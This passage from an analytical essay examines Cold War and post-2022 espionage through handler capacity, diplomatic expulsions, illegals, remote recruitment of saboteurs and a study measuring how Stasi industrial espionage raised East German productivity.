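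Golos had insisted that Silvermaster feared Russians and would never deal with them. But according to Vassiliev's *White Notebook No.2*, Silvermaster met Akhmerov in March 1944 and asked for permanent contact in June. An intermediary who controls access to sources also controls what the service knows about them, and Golos had a reason to exaggerate their fears.

Golos had earlier given up one group, three young engineers under Julius Rosenberg, because he had no time for them. He let Zarubin assign them to Semyon Semyonov, an officer who specialised in technology. Rosenberg said he began to receive proper direction only then, and Zarubin thought the group's material improved. The same agents seem to have produced more once an officer gave them more attention.

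### Agents per officer

The notes and cables show how many people particular handlers had, or how many Zarubin thought one officer could manage. They don't give the complete staff and agent lists needed to calculate an overall ratio of agents to staff.

| Handler | Date | People | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akhmerov | Late 1930s | At least 5 | All lost contact when he left |
| One officer, proposed by Zarubin | 1944 | 7 | Golos's own sources, one of whom had gone to Britain |
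| Elizabeth Bentley, Golos's assistant | April 1944 | 6 or 7 | Meetings on trips to Washington |
| Andrei Shevchenko | November 1944 | 7 | Sources around an aircraft factory in Buffalo |

The figures cluster around six or seven, but there are too few of them to establish a limit, and Akhmerov thought even Bentley's meetings with six or seven people were dangerous. Shevchenko had unusually good cover because his open job as a Soviet purchasing representative at Bell Aircraft gave him reasons to meet people in the industry. A colleague there also helped him.

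Officers in New York had less time for agents than the number of posts would suggest. The station chief in 1944, Stepan Apresyan, was 29 and had never worked abroad. His colleague Vladimir Pravdin, who ran the New York office of the Soviet news agency TASS, told Moscow that Apresyan could not cope. Pravdin also admitted that journalism left him little time for intelligence. One officer's cover job as a messenger and guard gave him no excuse to meet anyone important. Another spoke no English. The officer responsible for merchant ships had a severe heart attack from overwork. Apresyan protested in September that Moscow had taken away eight regular officers one after another, and he worried that the station would soon have no typist.

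### Bentley goes to the FBI

Bentley was Golos's courier by 1942, when the KGB forbade him to meet Silvermaster because the authorities were investigating Silvermaster. After Golos died, she regarded herself as the head of his network. She knew far more of its members than a courier needed to, and the KGB began reducing her role.

Akhmerov, who became Bentley's handler, repeatedly asked to meet her sources, and she usually found a reason why he couldn't. In April 1944 she told him that she worked for Browder. Browder had meanwhile given her another group of Washington officials, including the economist Victor Perlo. Zarubin knew of seven members and described them all as native-born citizens. More of the network now depended on Bentley, while the KGB was trying to divide it. Browder later conceded that he should not have handed the group to her, since she already had too much to do.

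Akhmerov sensed that Elizabeth Bentley disliked the Soviet service, but in June 1944 he judged her "indisputably 100 percent our person". He thought she was lonely and suggested that Moscow send a suitable officer for her to marry. In July he offered her $200 a month, which she declined after thinking about it overnight. That autumn the KGB awarded her a medal. In November 1945 she gave the FBI a 107-page statement.

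Taking away Elizabeth Bentley's sources may have helped turn her against the KGB. If so, the attempt to reduce the network's dependence on her contributed to its failure, though leaving all the sources with her would have been no safer. Rosenberg's group shows that dividing sources earlier could protect them. It had its own officer, and its members are not among the people the KGB later believed Bentley had exposed. The group survived until Harry Gold's confession in 1950.

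### Five networks and an idle station

Anatoly Gorsky, who had taken over as Bentley's handler while he was station chief in Washington, later listed the American networks that the Soviet services had lost. The list is published with his December 1949 report in *Gorsky Report* (2005). *“Gorsky’s List” (I)* (Chervonnaya, 2005) gives its official title as "Failures in the USA (1938–1948)". It covers five networks, each with a member who later talked to the FBI.

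| Network | Who talked | Others on the list, without Golos and Soviet staff |
|---|---|---|
| Karl | Whittaker Chambers | 19 |
| Redhead | Hede Massing | 4 |
| Tambourine | Louis Budenz | 4 |
| Sound and Myrna | Elizabeth Bentley | 35 |
| Berg and Art | Alexander Koral | 10 |

The list names 72 people besides the five who talked, but they were never all active spies at the same time. One had stopped work in 1937, and others were housewives, couriers or relatives. The list includes Currie, although Zarubin had described him only as somebody's acquaintance. The KGB also counted loosely elsewhere, listing the novelist Ernest Hemingway in its files as an agent recruited in 1941 while noting that he had provided nothing valuable.

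At seven people per officer, Bentley's 35 would have needed five officers, none of whom could have exposed more than a fifth of them. Golos had spared the KGB most of that staff, but his arrangement left one person able to name nearly everyone.

A shortage of officers does not explain the collapse that followed. The Washington station sent Moscow 17 messages in 1943, 410 in 1944 and 2,338 in 1945, so it was busier than ever when Bentley went to the FBI. The KGB then suspended contact with agents who might still have been useful. One of them, with the cover name Pink, had recruited five people and supplied many documents, and the KGB had no reason to suspect him. It still broke off contact with him in November 1945 and resumed it only in May 1948. Fear of further exposure seems the best explanation for the gap, and that fear must have grown in March 1949, when the FBI arrested Judith Coplon,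 a Justice Department employee, with her Soviet contact.

Gorsky reported that by December 1949 the Washington station had made no real effort to find new agents since the middle of the year and had not renewed contact with unexposed old agents. The few people it did approach were well-known Communist sympathisers or diplomats from friendly countries who lacked the information Moscow wanted.

Poor staffing mattered here too. The station chief was also the Soviet ambassador and had almost no time for intelligence. His deputy, Georgy Sokolov, had made no useful contacts since arriving in November 1948. Headquarters planned to replace him, and colleagues accused him of laziness and cowardice. Sokolov rejected both charges and blamed his poor English. Planners in Moscow wanted several dozen new intelligence officers who spoke English. They also wanted more genuine diplomats at the embassy, so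 that intelligence officers could spend less time on their cover jobs.

More officers would not have restored the wartime network, because its members had lost their access. Gorsky describes most of those who had worked in government as former officials. There were also fewer potential replacements. A Soviet plan of March 1950 proposed recruiting supporters of Roosevelt's New Deal, but acknowledged that many had lost their government jobs and that others were hiding their views. It is hard to tell how many had stopped sympathising with the Soviet Union and how many were afraid, but either made an approach less likely to succeed.

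The Washington station's plan for 1950 listed seven agents. The most valuable was William Weisband, whose task was to report on American attempts to break Soviet codes. When the American authorities arrested him that August, the KGB wondered whether one of the 14 people who had served as his contact over the years had betrayed him. By February 1951 the station had one agent left.

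## What happened when governments expelled intelligence officers

Mass expulsions remove handlers within weeks but leave insiders in their jobs. Espionage should therefore fall for a time if it scales with handler capacity, and barely change if it scales with foreign-national headcount.

Governments expel intelligence officers because they can rarely prosecute them. Officers with diplomatic posts have immunity, so the host country can only send them home. At least 79 countries expelled more than 1,500 Soviet officials, most of them intelligence officers, between 1946 and 1991 (Riehle 2023, *Soviet and Russian Diplomatic Expulsions*). A typical espionage case led to the expulsion of one or two officers, too few to test either hypothesis, but four expulsions were much larger.

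| Expulsion | Officials removed | Share believed to be intelligence officers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1971 | 105 | All |
| France, 1983 | 47, then nearly 150 from nine other countries | All |
| United States, 1986 | 80 | All, though some were clerks and technicians |
| Europe, from 2022 | More than 750 by late 2024 | About two-thirds of the first 600; later "the great majority" |

These shares come from the expelling governments or their historians, who had reasons to present every expelled official as a spy.

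### Britain in 1971

MI5 had spent years urging governments to act against the growing number of Soviet intelligence officers in London, who threatened to overwhelm its small staff. Oleg Lyalin, a KGB officer who gathered information on targets for wartime sabotage, defected in September 1971. Three weeks later Britain expelled 90 Soviet officials and barred 15 others from returning. MuckRock's *A counterintelligence success years in the making* quotes a Guardian report from the time that put these officials at nearly 20% of the 550 Soviet diplomats in Britain.

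According to Andrew's *The later Cold War*, after the expulsions the KGB put most Soviet agents in Britain "on ice" for several years and had to ask Soviet bloc and Cuban services to help fill the gap. Most of these agents presumably still had their jobs and access, but the KGB could no longer meet them safely. Soviet intelligence later made a limited recovery, mainly in scientific and technical espionage, but had far fewer successes in Britain than in the United States.

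Andrew may have been inclined to judge the expulsions favourably, because he wrote the authorised history of MI5, which had campaigned for them. KGB veterans were at least as emphatic about their effect. The Military Intelligence Museum cites the memoirs of two of them. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, called the expulsions a crippling blow. Oleg Gordievsky, who served in the London station in the 1980s, thought that KGB operations in Britain never recovered. Gordievsky was secretly working for Britain by then, but he knew the station first-hand.

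The damage lasted partly because Britain also blocked replacements. The US State Department's *Expulsion of Soviet Representatives from Foreign Countries 1970-81* explains that, under terms Britain set in 1971, the Soviet Union could not replace an official whom Britain expelled. When Britain expelled Viktor Lazin, a second secretary, in August 1981, 46 Soviet diplomats remained in London, as many as Britain had in Moscow. An intelligence service that loses both an officer and the post has to take another post from its own country's diplomats or do without.

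The expulsions did not disrupt the KGB's contact with Geoffrey Prime, probably its most important British agent of the 1970s. Prime worked at GCHQ, the agency that intercepts foreign communications, until 1977. The KGB had recruited him in Berlin and met him only outside Britain, so it relied on handlers in other countries, whom Britain could not expel.

Volunteers also kept coming. At Easter 1983 Michael Bettaney, a disaffected MI5 officer, pushed an envelope through the letter box of Arkadi Guk, the KGB's station chief in London. The envelope contained MI5's case for expelling three Soviet officers the month before and explained how MI5 had detected them. Guk suspected a trick and ignored this and Bettaney's other approaches. Gordievsky told the British, who caught Bettaney. A larger Soviet station would not have helped Bettaney, because Guk already had the material and did not trust it.

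The effects of losing the officers are hard to separate from those of Lyalin's defection. Lyalin knew the names and work of many KGB officers, so the KGB would have had reason to suspend its agents even if Britain had expelled nobody. Kalugin blamed both the expulsions and the defection. Riehle reports that Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who secretly copied its files, thought the service worried more about what Lyalin had revealed of its sabotage plans than about the expulsions. But such scares usually pass, so the missing officers and the ban on replacing them more easily explain the slow recovery over the following decade.

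### The Farewell files

Vladimir Vetrov was a KGB colonel and engineer who evaluated stolen technology in Moscow. In 1981 he began passing files to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. His files exposed Line X, the KGB branch that collected scientific and technical secrets abroad. Weiss, a White House official who read the material, writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that it named more than 200 Line X officers at ten stations and gave more than 100 leads to people they had recruited. Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*, puts the number of officers at 250. Weiss counts 4,000 documents, but Riehle counts just over 4,000 pages, so there were probably far fewer than 4,000 separate documents.

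If the leads were nearly complete, Line X had about one recruit for every two officers, whereas individual handlers in wartime America had six or seven recruits. The leads were surely incomplete, but Line X officers also spent much of their time on work that required no agents. For example, Weiss describes a Soviet agricultural delegation of 100 people, about a third of whom were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

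The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) reports that the whole Soviet programme collected more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 technical documents for the country's weapons industries between 1976 and 1980. By the early 1980s it was collecting 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of equipment and about 100,000 documents a year. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar had saved their designers about five years. The report does not name its sources, but its figures are the kind that Vetrov's summary reports contained.

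Most of this material was less valuable than the totals suggest. Soviet industry used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents in its military research. Some of it came from trade officials, scientific exchanges and commercial databases. The programme met only about a third of Soviet industry's requests each year, some of them only partly. The KGB, the GRU and their East European allies accounted for 60 to 70% of the requests met in full, and for about 90% of those that Soviet officials considered most significant. Intelligence officers therefore mattered most for the material that the Soviet Union valued most. They sometimes bribed people inside American companies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East*.

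France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983 and shared the names of others with its allies. Over the next several weeks, nine more countries expelled nearly 150. Line X operations in Europe collapsed, according to Weiss, who had worked on the American response to the files. But the KGB replaced the expelled officers and rebuilt its collection, as two of its technology officers revealed when they defected in 1991, one in Italy and one in Belgium. Weiss was therefore wrong to say that the core of Soviet technology collection "would not recover". The Belgian case led to further expulsions in April 1992. Some of the officers expelled then had handled an agent recruited as early as 1967, who seems to have kept spying, or at least kept in touch, through the 1983 expulsions.

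The recovery may have begun well before 1991. In September 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense expected the Soviet programme to satisfy more than 5,000 requests in the five years to the end of 1985, up from about 3,500 in the previous five. That seems inconsistent with a collapse lasting years, although the forecast may rest on figures from before the expulsions, and it covers more than Line X. Expelled officers also remained useful elsewhere. Kalugin said that some went to East Berlin and travelled from there into West Germany. Riehle found at least 17 Soviet officers who reappeared in a new country after an expulsion. One of them, among the 47 expelled from France, was expelled again by Zaire in 1987.

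Vetrov's case is a poor test of the effect of losing handlers alone, because he also exposed agents. Weiss credits the Western response with the expulsion or compromise of about 200 officers "and their sources". The CIA also used Vetrov's list of the technology the Soviet Union wanted to supply the Soviets with faulty products, including computer chips, turbines and plans for chemical plants. Any fall in useful technology after 1983 could have come from missing officers, exposed agents or sabotaged goods. The later rebuilding is better evidence for the capacity hypothesis, because Western engineers were still there in 1983 and collection revived once the KGB had officers to do it.

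### The American expulsions of 1986

The United States ordered 25 members of the Soviet mission to the United Nations to leave in September 1986, and another 55 officials in October. *Soviets' spy network damaged, U.S. believes* (Matthews, 1986) reports that American officials told reporters the expulsions had removed nearly all the intelligence officers from the San Francisco consulate and many of the senior ones from Washington. They believed that about a third of all Soviet diplomats in the country were spies. Those expelled also included code clerks, report writers and communications specialists, so fewer than 80 were handlers.

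The officials stressed experience more than numbers. The KGB gave its most sensitive American agents, such as John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, to officers on their second, third or fourth tour in the United States. A junior officer could replace one of them within weeks but could not quickly learn the judgement needed to meet such an agent without leading the FBI to him. This suggests that a station has less handler capacity than its size implies.

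Outside experts expected a much smaller effect. In *55 Soviets ousted; experts see limited spy activity effects* (Gertz, 1986), Angelo Codevilla, a former Senate intelligence staff member, said the Soviets might recover within three months and saw "no net long-term gain to U.S. security". He thought officers under diplomatic cover worked more on propaganda and scouting for possible recruits than on running spies. A former head of FBI intelligence pointed out that more than 2,000 other Soviet bloc officials and representatives remained.

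These were forecasts from the week of the expulsions, and the officials were defending a policy. Later cases offer some support to the sceptics. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, had volunteered to the KGB in 1985 and was working in Rome when the United States expelled the 80. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had volunteered by letter, left documents in hidden places instead of meeting his handlers. Ames was still spying for Moscow after 1991, and the FBI did not arrest Hanssen until 2001. Neither man needed a scout to find him or depended on regular meetings in Washington with an experienced officer. But we cannot tell from two volunteers whether the KGB recruited fewer people who had not volunteered after the expulsions.

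Expulsions also make it more likely that the remaining officers will be watched. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Protests Soviet Ouster of 5 Envoys, Will Retaliate* reported that the State Department justified the cuts at the UN mission partly by saying that it had become too expensive for the FBI to watch so many spies. Suppose that a country has 100 hostile officers on its soil and can follow 40 of them, leaving 60 free to meet agents unobserved. If it expels 40 officers and keeps the same surveillance teams, it can follow 40 of the remaining 60, leaving only 20 free. In this invented example, a 40% cut in officers reduces the number unwatched by two-thirds, so expulsions can reduce the capacity to handle agents by a larger share than they reduce staff.

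Expulsion loses its advantage if the foreign intelligence service sends unfamiliar replacements, because counterintelligence officers must then work out again which diplomats are spies. In 1985, after Gordievsky defected, Denmark's security service recommended expelling 11 KGB officers from Copenhagen. The government let them stay because it thought it wiser to watch and obstruct officers it already knew. The expelling country also loses some of its own people, since Moscow almost always retaliates.

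### Officers under false identities

American officials thought in 1986 that the Soviets might rely more on illegals, officers or agents who live abroad under false identities with no visible tie to their government. A host country can't expel people it hasn't identified, and illegals can stay even when an embassy closes. Akhmerov, who handled sources in wartime Washington, was an illegal. Britain's cabinet secretary had raised the same possibility before the 1971 expulsions. According to Aspects of History's *Espionage In The UK*, MI5's director-general replied that illegals were much harder to run and could not actively recruit.

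*The Soviet intelligence illegals program in the face of counterintelligence pressure* (Riehle, 2026) traces 62 illegals who worked in the United States or Canada between the Second World War and the end of the Soviet Union, or whom Moscow meant to send there. Many spent years establishing a false identity and did little else. Albert Dittrich, an East German student, began training in 1973 and reached New York in 1978 as Jack Barsky, the name of an American boy who had died at ten. His first task was to get an American passport. He was still trying when he began to doubt his mission in 1988, and he broke with Moscow by claiming to have contracted HIV. William Fisher, better known as Rudolf Abel, lived in the United States for nine years and became a Soviet hero, but according to Mitrokhin he did no intelligence work there beyond establishing himself.

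Some illegals handled or recruited agents. Dalibar Valoušek, a former Czechoslovak border guard living as a German immigrant, handled a productive source in Canada before the FBI confronted him in 1977 and turned him into a double agent. A couple who had become Peruvian citizens recruited five agents, either in Peru or after moving to Washington in about 1983. The couple's success shows that MI5's director-general was wrong to say that illegals could not recruit, though recruiting was difficult for them, as the director-general said.

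Illegals were vulnerable partly because they were isolated. Yevgeniy Brik, a KGB illegal in Canada, told a married lover who he was, and she persuaded him to turn himself in. A Canadian policeman with debts then sold the secret to the KGB, and Brik spent 15 years in a Soviet prison. In New York, Reino Häyhänen drank, got into fights, beat his wife and spent a hollow coin meant for secret messages. Moscow recalled him in 1957, but he defected on the way and led the FBI to Fisher.

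Riehle's list leaves out any illegals whom neither defectors nor counterintelligence officers discovered, so it probably makes the programme look worse than it was. In the mid-1960s the FBI began searching immigration records, payments from Swiss banks and arrivals through Canada for signs of illegals, but by 1970 it had found none. Moscow may have been sending very few by then, or the searches may have missed them. Mitrokhin retired in 1984, so he could not have known about later arrivals.

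Illegals took too long to prepare to replace officers expelled at a few weeks' notice. The number known to have been sent to North America fell after the 1960s and rose slightly from about 1978, eight years before the American expulsions. Giving an officer a false name for a short mission is quicker. Poland expelled the Russian military attaché Eduard Shishmakov in 2014. Polish officials later recognised him as Eduard Shirokov, whom investigators had linked to an attempted coup in Montenegro. He had no diplomatic cover there and left before anyone arrested him.

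### Europe after 2022

Within six weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, 29 countries had expelled nearly 500 Russian officials. Over the following year, governments expelled more than 200 more. In MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022), McCallum said that European countries had expelled more than 600 Russian officials that year and judged over 400 of them to be spies. He later put the total at more than 750, "the great majority of them spies", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Russia is on a ‘sustained mission' to create mayhem on Europe's streets*. Britain announced no expulsions in response to the invasion, but in the preceding years it had refused more than 100 Russian diplomatic visa applications, which stopped Moscow from rebuilding its London station.

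These expulsions are in one way a cleaner test than those of 1971 and 1983, because governments were responding to the invasion rather than to a defector who had just exposed a network. Most Russian agents therefore had no special reason to think anyone had named them. In July 2022 Richard Moore, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, said the expulsions had halved Russia's ability to spy in Europe. Moore was well placed to judge, but he gave no count of agents or recruitments before and after, and five months was too short to see how Russia would adapt. The war also made many Europeans less willing to help Russia and much more suspicious of Russians, which would have reduced recruitment even without the expulsions.

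Russia began to hire people in Europe over the internet. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) presents this as an attempt to rebuild what Russia had lost in the expulsions. The recruiter can stay in Russia, where no European government can expel or arrest him. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia* describes Oemis Romagoza Durruthy, a Cuban-born dance teacher who hired at least a dozen people for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024. The outlet is Ukrainian and has an interest in publicising Russian sabotage, but the method is also familiar in Germany. Euronews' *Low-level agents in Germany* (2025) describes a "covert shadow force" there.

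The timing fits the idea that remote hiring replaced handlers. *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* (Jones, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counted three Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024, a rise that followed the largest expulsion of intelligence officers in history. But the count covers physical attacks, not recruits or stolen secrets, and it includes attacks that involved no remote hiring. European countries were also arming Ukraine by then, which gave Russia new reasons to burn warehouses and damage railways. It might have hired saboteurs even if its officers had not been expelled.

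Hired strangers would be a clearer sign of substitution if they did the work that the expelled officers had done, but most do not. Romagoza Durruthy hired more people than a typical wartime handler in America managed, but that comparison overstates how much handling he did. A wartime handler met the same people for years, calmed their fears, gave them tasks and checked their reports. Someone who hires an arsonist for one night needs only a target, a price and a way to pay, and can hire another if the police arrest the first.

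Access is the larger difference. Anyone can approach the outside of a warehouse, so a saboteur can be a student or a petty criminal whom the recruiter has never met. Secret documents are available only to people whom an employer has admitted and often screened. Few of them are likely to be looking for quick money from strangers on Telegram, and those who are may already be under suspicion. Reliability also matters more in espionage. A recruiter can confirm a fire from the local news, but a stolen document may be false, incomplete or bait from a counterintelligence service. Guk turned away a genuine MI5 officer because he feared a trap, and a recruiter who knows a source only as an account name has even less information for judging whether the source is genuine.

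The rise in sabotage therefore shows that a service can hire many people without a station when the work requires no access, but it is little evidence of how many insiders the same service can recruit. Remote hires may still help with espionage indirectly by photographing a site from the road, delivering money or emptying a hiding place, which would leave the remaining officers more time for their agents. Russian services also have other substitutes for a station. *Constrained yet Dangerous* (Hosaka, 2026) discusses foreign intelligence work that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, conducts from Russian territory. An insider who travels to Russia can meet a handler there, as Prime met his outside Britain.

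Recruiters could also contact insiders directly online, as Chinese services have tried to do through LinkedIn, and expulsions would do little to stop them. The agent would still have to trust someone he or she had never met, but for much less time if the whole secret fitted into one file. Most of the agents the KGB suspended in 1971 were useful because they could keep supplying material, and they needed someone to collect it. An insider who can copy everything at once and send it abroad may need a handler only once.

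## East German agents in West German industry

The foreign branch of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had far more staff than the Soviet stations in America, and West Germany was a much easier target. West Germans spoke its officers' language, and many had relatives across the border. East Germans could also move west in large numbers until the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Expulsions were less of a threat to the branch because it worked mostly without embassies until the early 1970s. A shortage of handlers or of people with ties to the East should not have held it back, so its history may show what else limits recruitment.

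### Staff and agents

The branch, whose German initials were HVA, began in 1951 with 12 employees. It had 430 in 1955, 1,066 in 1972 and 3,299 in 1989, according to *Dienstanweisung Nr. HV A 1/88* from Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi files. Another 1,479 people worked for it under cover in 1989, for a total of 4,778.

That year the HVA had about 1,550 agents in West Germany, most of whom were not insiders. Its O-sources worked inside a target institution, while its A-sources got information from people with access. The remaining agents presumably included couriers and other helpers.

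| People in West Germany, 1989 | Number | HVA employees per person |
|---|---|---|
| All agents | 1,550 | 3.1 |
| O-sources and A-sources | 582 | 8.2 |
| O-sources only | 449 | 10.6 |

The HVA looks much less efficient than handlers in wartime America, who had six or seven agents each, partly because the HVA's 4,778 employees included analysts and propagandists as well as handlers, and also ran about 13,400 informants inside East Germany. Counting those informants, the HVA had about three agents per employee. The Stasi as a whole had 12,000 to 13,000 handlers for some 189,000 informants, or roughly 15 each. Nearly all of those informants lived in East Germany, where a handler could meet them without worrying about a hostile security service.

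The number of West Germans who spied over the whole Cold War is much less certain. Stasi-Mediathek estimates about 6,000 for the HVA over 40 years and at least 12,000 for all branches of the Stasi. The CIA's *West Arbeit des MfS*, a 2002 review, gives 20,000 to 30,000. Stasi officers destroyed many of their files on the West after the regime fell, so nobody can determine the total by counting names.

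### Migrants and students

Before 1961, the HVA often hid its agents among people moving west. After careful training, Günter Guillaume and his wife Christel moved in 1956 to spy on the Social Democratic Party. He rose to become a personal aide to Chancellor Willy Brandt and could read highly secret papers. West German authorities arrested him in April 1974, and Brandt resigned. An agent who arrived with no position might need many years to reach anything secret.

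West German law treated East Germans as fellow citizens, so a count of foreign nationals would have missed Guillaume. A count of everyone who had come from the East would have included him, but also many refugees who had left because they disliked the regime.

The Wall made it much harder to send people west unnoticed. The Stasi then relied more on recruiting West Germans, particularly at universities, according to *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), an economic study based on Stasi records. Students had little access to sensitive information but could later get jobs that gave them a great deal. Most of the technology informants recruited this way were men with engineering or science degrees, and many held middle-ranking jobs. Dieter Feuerstein, an engineer at the aerospace company MBB, passed on top-secret military plans. Others worked at the electronics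 firms AEG-Telefunken and Texas Instruments. Some informants worked in personnel departments, where they were probably well placed to spot other recruits.

These agents were West German citizens, many of them recruited in West Germany. The strict headcount hypothesis counts only foreign nationals, so it does not cover them. A looser version would count everyone with family in the East, but no breakdown of agents by family origin exists to test it. Pressure on relatives was probably not the usual method. Stasi-Mediathek reports that the Stasi's informants mostly cooperated out of conviction, less often for money and least often because of blackmail, although those informants were overwhelmingly East German.

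The short distance between the two countries also made agents easier to run. *Out of Sight* (2008), a history of East German industrial espionage, describes a meeting in March 1985 in Gera, an East German town near the Bavarian border. A West German businessman and politician handed over 3,000 semiconductors and a computer monitor he had smuggled in. Because the handover took place in East Germany, West Germany could not expel anyone who received the goods. The delivery also did not require an insider, since a businessman could buy chips that the Western trade embargo kept from East German factories.

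Few other countries could copy these arrangements. An East German officer or agent could pass as an ordinary West German, claim citizenship on arrival and explain visits home as family trips. A service whose people look or sound foreign in the target country, or whose agents must cross an ocean to meet a handler, would have to put more effort into each recruit. The East German figures are therefore closer to an upper limit for a service of this size than to a typical result.

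### Did recruitment level off?

If handlers were the main limit, the number of agents should have grown with the HVA's staff. If the HVA had instead begun to run out of suitable West Germans, recruitment should have slowed even as the staff grew. Testing this requires the number of active agents in each year, but the surviving figures give it only for 1989. A total of 6,000 over 40 years could mean about 150 recruits every year, or a slow start followed by several hundred a year.

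The number of scientific and technical items that reached East Berlin is a poor substitute, but it is available for each year. In Glitz and Meyersson's data, it fell from 12,145 in 1971 to 6,740 in 1979, then rose to 15,658 in 1988. The annual flow grew by 46% between 1972 and 1988, while the HVA's staff, excluding those under cover, roughly tripled between 1972 and 1989.

This may not be evidence of diminishing returns, because much of the new staff may have worked on politics, military affairs or propaganda. The science and technology sector had only about 260 employees at the end of 1988, and it may have grown at a different rate from the rest. The number of items is also an unreliable guide to the number of agents, since one well-placed person with a camera can send hundreds.

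The dates when informants first appear in the records suggest otherwise. Glitz and Meyersson find that recruitment of technology informants continued throughout the period and increased from the mid-1980s. But informants also kept dropping out, so the network may not have grown, and the records cannot show whether the number of agents levelled off.

Access seems to have been scarce even when handlers and sympathisers were not. Half of the technology informants supplied four items or fewer in their whole careers. Glitz and Meyersson attribute this partly to the Stasi's caution and partly to most informants' difficulty in reaching anything relevant. Hiring more handlers would have done little to increase the output of informants whose jobs gave them no access to useful material.

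### Measuring what the espionage was worth

Glitz and Meyersson set out to measure how much the stolen information helped East German industry. Their main source is SIRA, an HVA database that survived by luck. Whenever information arrived, the handler's unit filled in a form with the date and the source's code name, registration number and reliability, and evaluators then added keywords. The science and technology part of the database lists 189,725 items received from 2,968 informants worldwide between 1968 and 1989.

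Items were matched to 16 industrial sectors by assigning the 2,000 most common keywords, where possible, to one or more sectors. An item with the keywords "machine building" and "automobile manufacturing", for example, counted once under each sector. About 19% of items had no usable keyword and were dropped. Computers and electronics received by far the most items, about 100,000, followed by chemicals with about 33,000.

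Next, they estimated each sector's total factor productivity, which is the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If W is West German productivity in a sector and E is East German productivity, their main equation is:

change in ln(W/E) over the next three years = ρ × (items per million euros of East German output over the past three years) + η × (gap in patent applications) − θ × ln(W/E) today + sector effect + year effect + error

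A negative ρ means the gap narrowed after more information arrived. In the 2017 version, ρ was −0.049. The gap would therefore have narrowed by about 7% over three years in a sector that received 1.4 more items per million euros of output, a typical difference in the data.

The difficulty is that the Stasi did not choose its targets at random. If it sent more agents into sectors where East Germany was about to fall behind, espionage would look less useful than it was. If it chose sectors that were about to catch up anyway, espionage would look more useful. A burst of West German invention could also widen the gap and give agents more to steal at the same time. The sector effects and patent figures deal with some of this, and the authors tried two further methods:

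- They predicted each sector's flow of information from informants who were already active in 1970, keeping those informants' original spread across sectors. Later changes in the Stasi's priorities could not have affected where those people had started. This gave a ρ of −0.066.
- They looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, often, they argue, because of retirement or a lost job. This gave −0.121. The method would exaggerate the effect if West German counterintelligence had concentrated on sectors that were advancing quickly, though the authors found no sign that it did.

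They also tested whether East German espionage predicted changes in the productivity gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which never received the stolen information. It did not, so the main result is less likely to reflect only unusual years in West German industry.

Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without the espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. A ratio of 35%, for instance, would have been about 30%. The study's earlier 2017 version implied a reduction of only about 6%, so the estimate depends heavily on the method of calculation.

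Another reason for caution is that the study covers only sixteen sectors. When Glitz and Meyersson used output per worker instead of total factor productivity, a result as strong as theirs would have arisen by chance about one time in eight, according to the appendix to the final version of their paper. When they measured changes over one year instead of three, the method based on departing informants gave an effect in the opposite direction, although departures predicted the flow of information poorly in that test. The evidence that espionage helped East Germany is fairly good, but the 13.3% figure is much less certain.

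Other countries might also gain less from espionage than East Germany did, because it had a planned economy and could not legally buy much Western technology. Its stolen documents replaced purchases that most countries could make. The study also does not measure how much West Germany lost. It found almost no effect on West German productivity growth, probably because East and West German firms seldom competed for the same customers.

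### A few valuable items

From 1980 the Stasi graded incoming information on a scale from one to five. It graded about 40% of the items in the database, rating two-thirds of those "average" and only 2.8% "very valuable". When Glitz and Meyersson estimated a separate effect for each grade, very valuable items had a large effect on productivity. They estimated that one such item had about the same effect as 70 ordinary ones. Items graded "average" or "valuable" had no clear effect.

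The exact multiple is not reliable. Many missing grades were filled in using each informant's average, and items graded as low in value also seemed to help, which makes little sense if the grades were accurate. Still, very valuable items stood out with or without the filled-in grades. The pattern is also plausible, since a factory that has the key step of a manufacturing process gains little from another thousand pages about it. As with the KGB's technology collection, much of what arrived was probably of no use.

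Informants differed just as widely in how much they sent. The 20 most productive, fewer than 1% of the total, supplied 42,499 items, or 22% of everything in the database. The most productive, code-named Froebel, sent 5,344 items from the East German embassy in Washington. Someone in that position was probably not an insider at an American company, so the number of items an informant sent is a bad measure of insider access.

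The study shows that a few items had most of the effect and, separately, that a few informants sent a large share of the items. It does not quite establish that a handful of spies did nearly all the damage, because the most valuable documents could have come from dozens of people who each sent one. The hunt for the one-megabit memory chip falls somewhere between these two patterns. In November 1986 the head of the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples. An informant with the code name Zelter, who was among the 20 most productive, supplied manufacturing information in May 1988. Another, Joker, who was not in the top 20, obtained chip technology that September.

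The number of agents is a poor measure of harm. Suppose a company has 100 spies, two of whom can reach its most important designs. If it removes 50 at random, there is about a 25% chance that it will miss both of those two and prevent almost none of the harm, despite halving the number of spies.

The number of people with access is also misleading if it treats every kind of access alike. A larger workforce gives a foreign service more chances to find someone useful, but the risk each extra employee adds depends on what that employee can copy. West German employers already knew which of their engineers could reach something valuable, while the HVA had to spend years finding out.

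## Americans who spied, 1947–2015: volunteers and recruits

Herbig's study for the US Defense Department covers 209 people. Some were never convicted because they defected, died or received immunity, but she included them if there was clear evidence that they had spied or tried to. She used public sources and grouped people by the year they began to spy, which could be decades before their arrest.

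All 209 spies were American citizens, and under American law only citizens are eligible for access to classified information. The figures therefore show how much espionage remains when a government keeps foreign nationals away from most of its secrets. They also show how the spies and the foreign services found each other.

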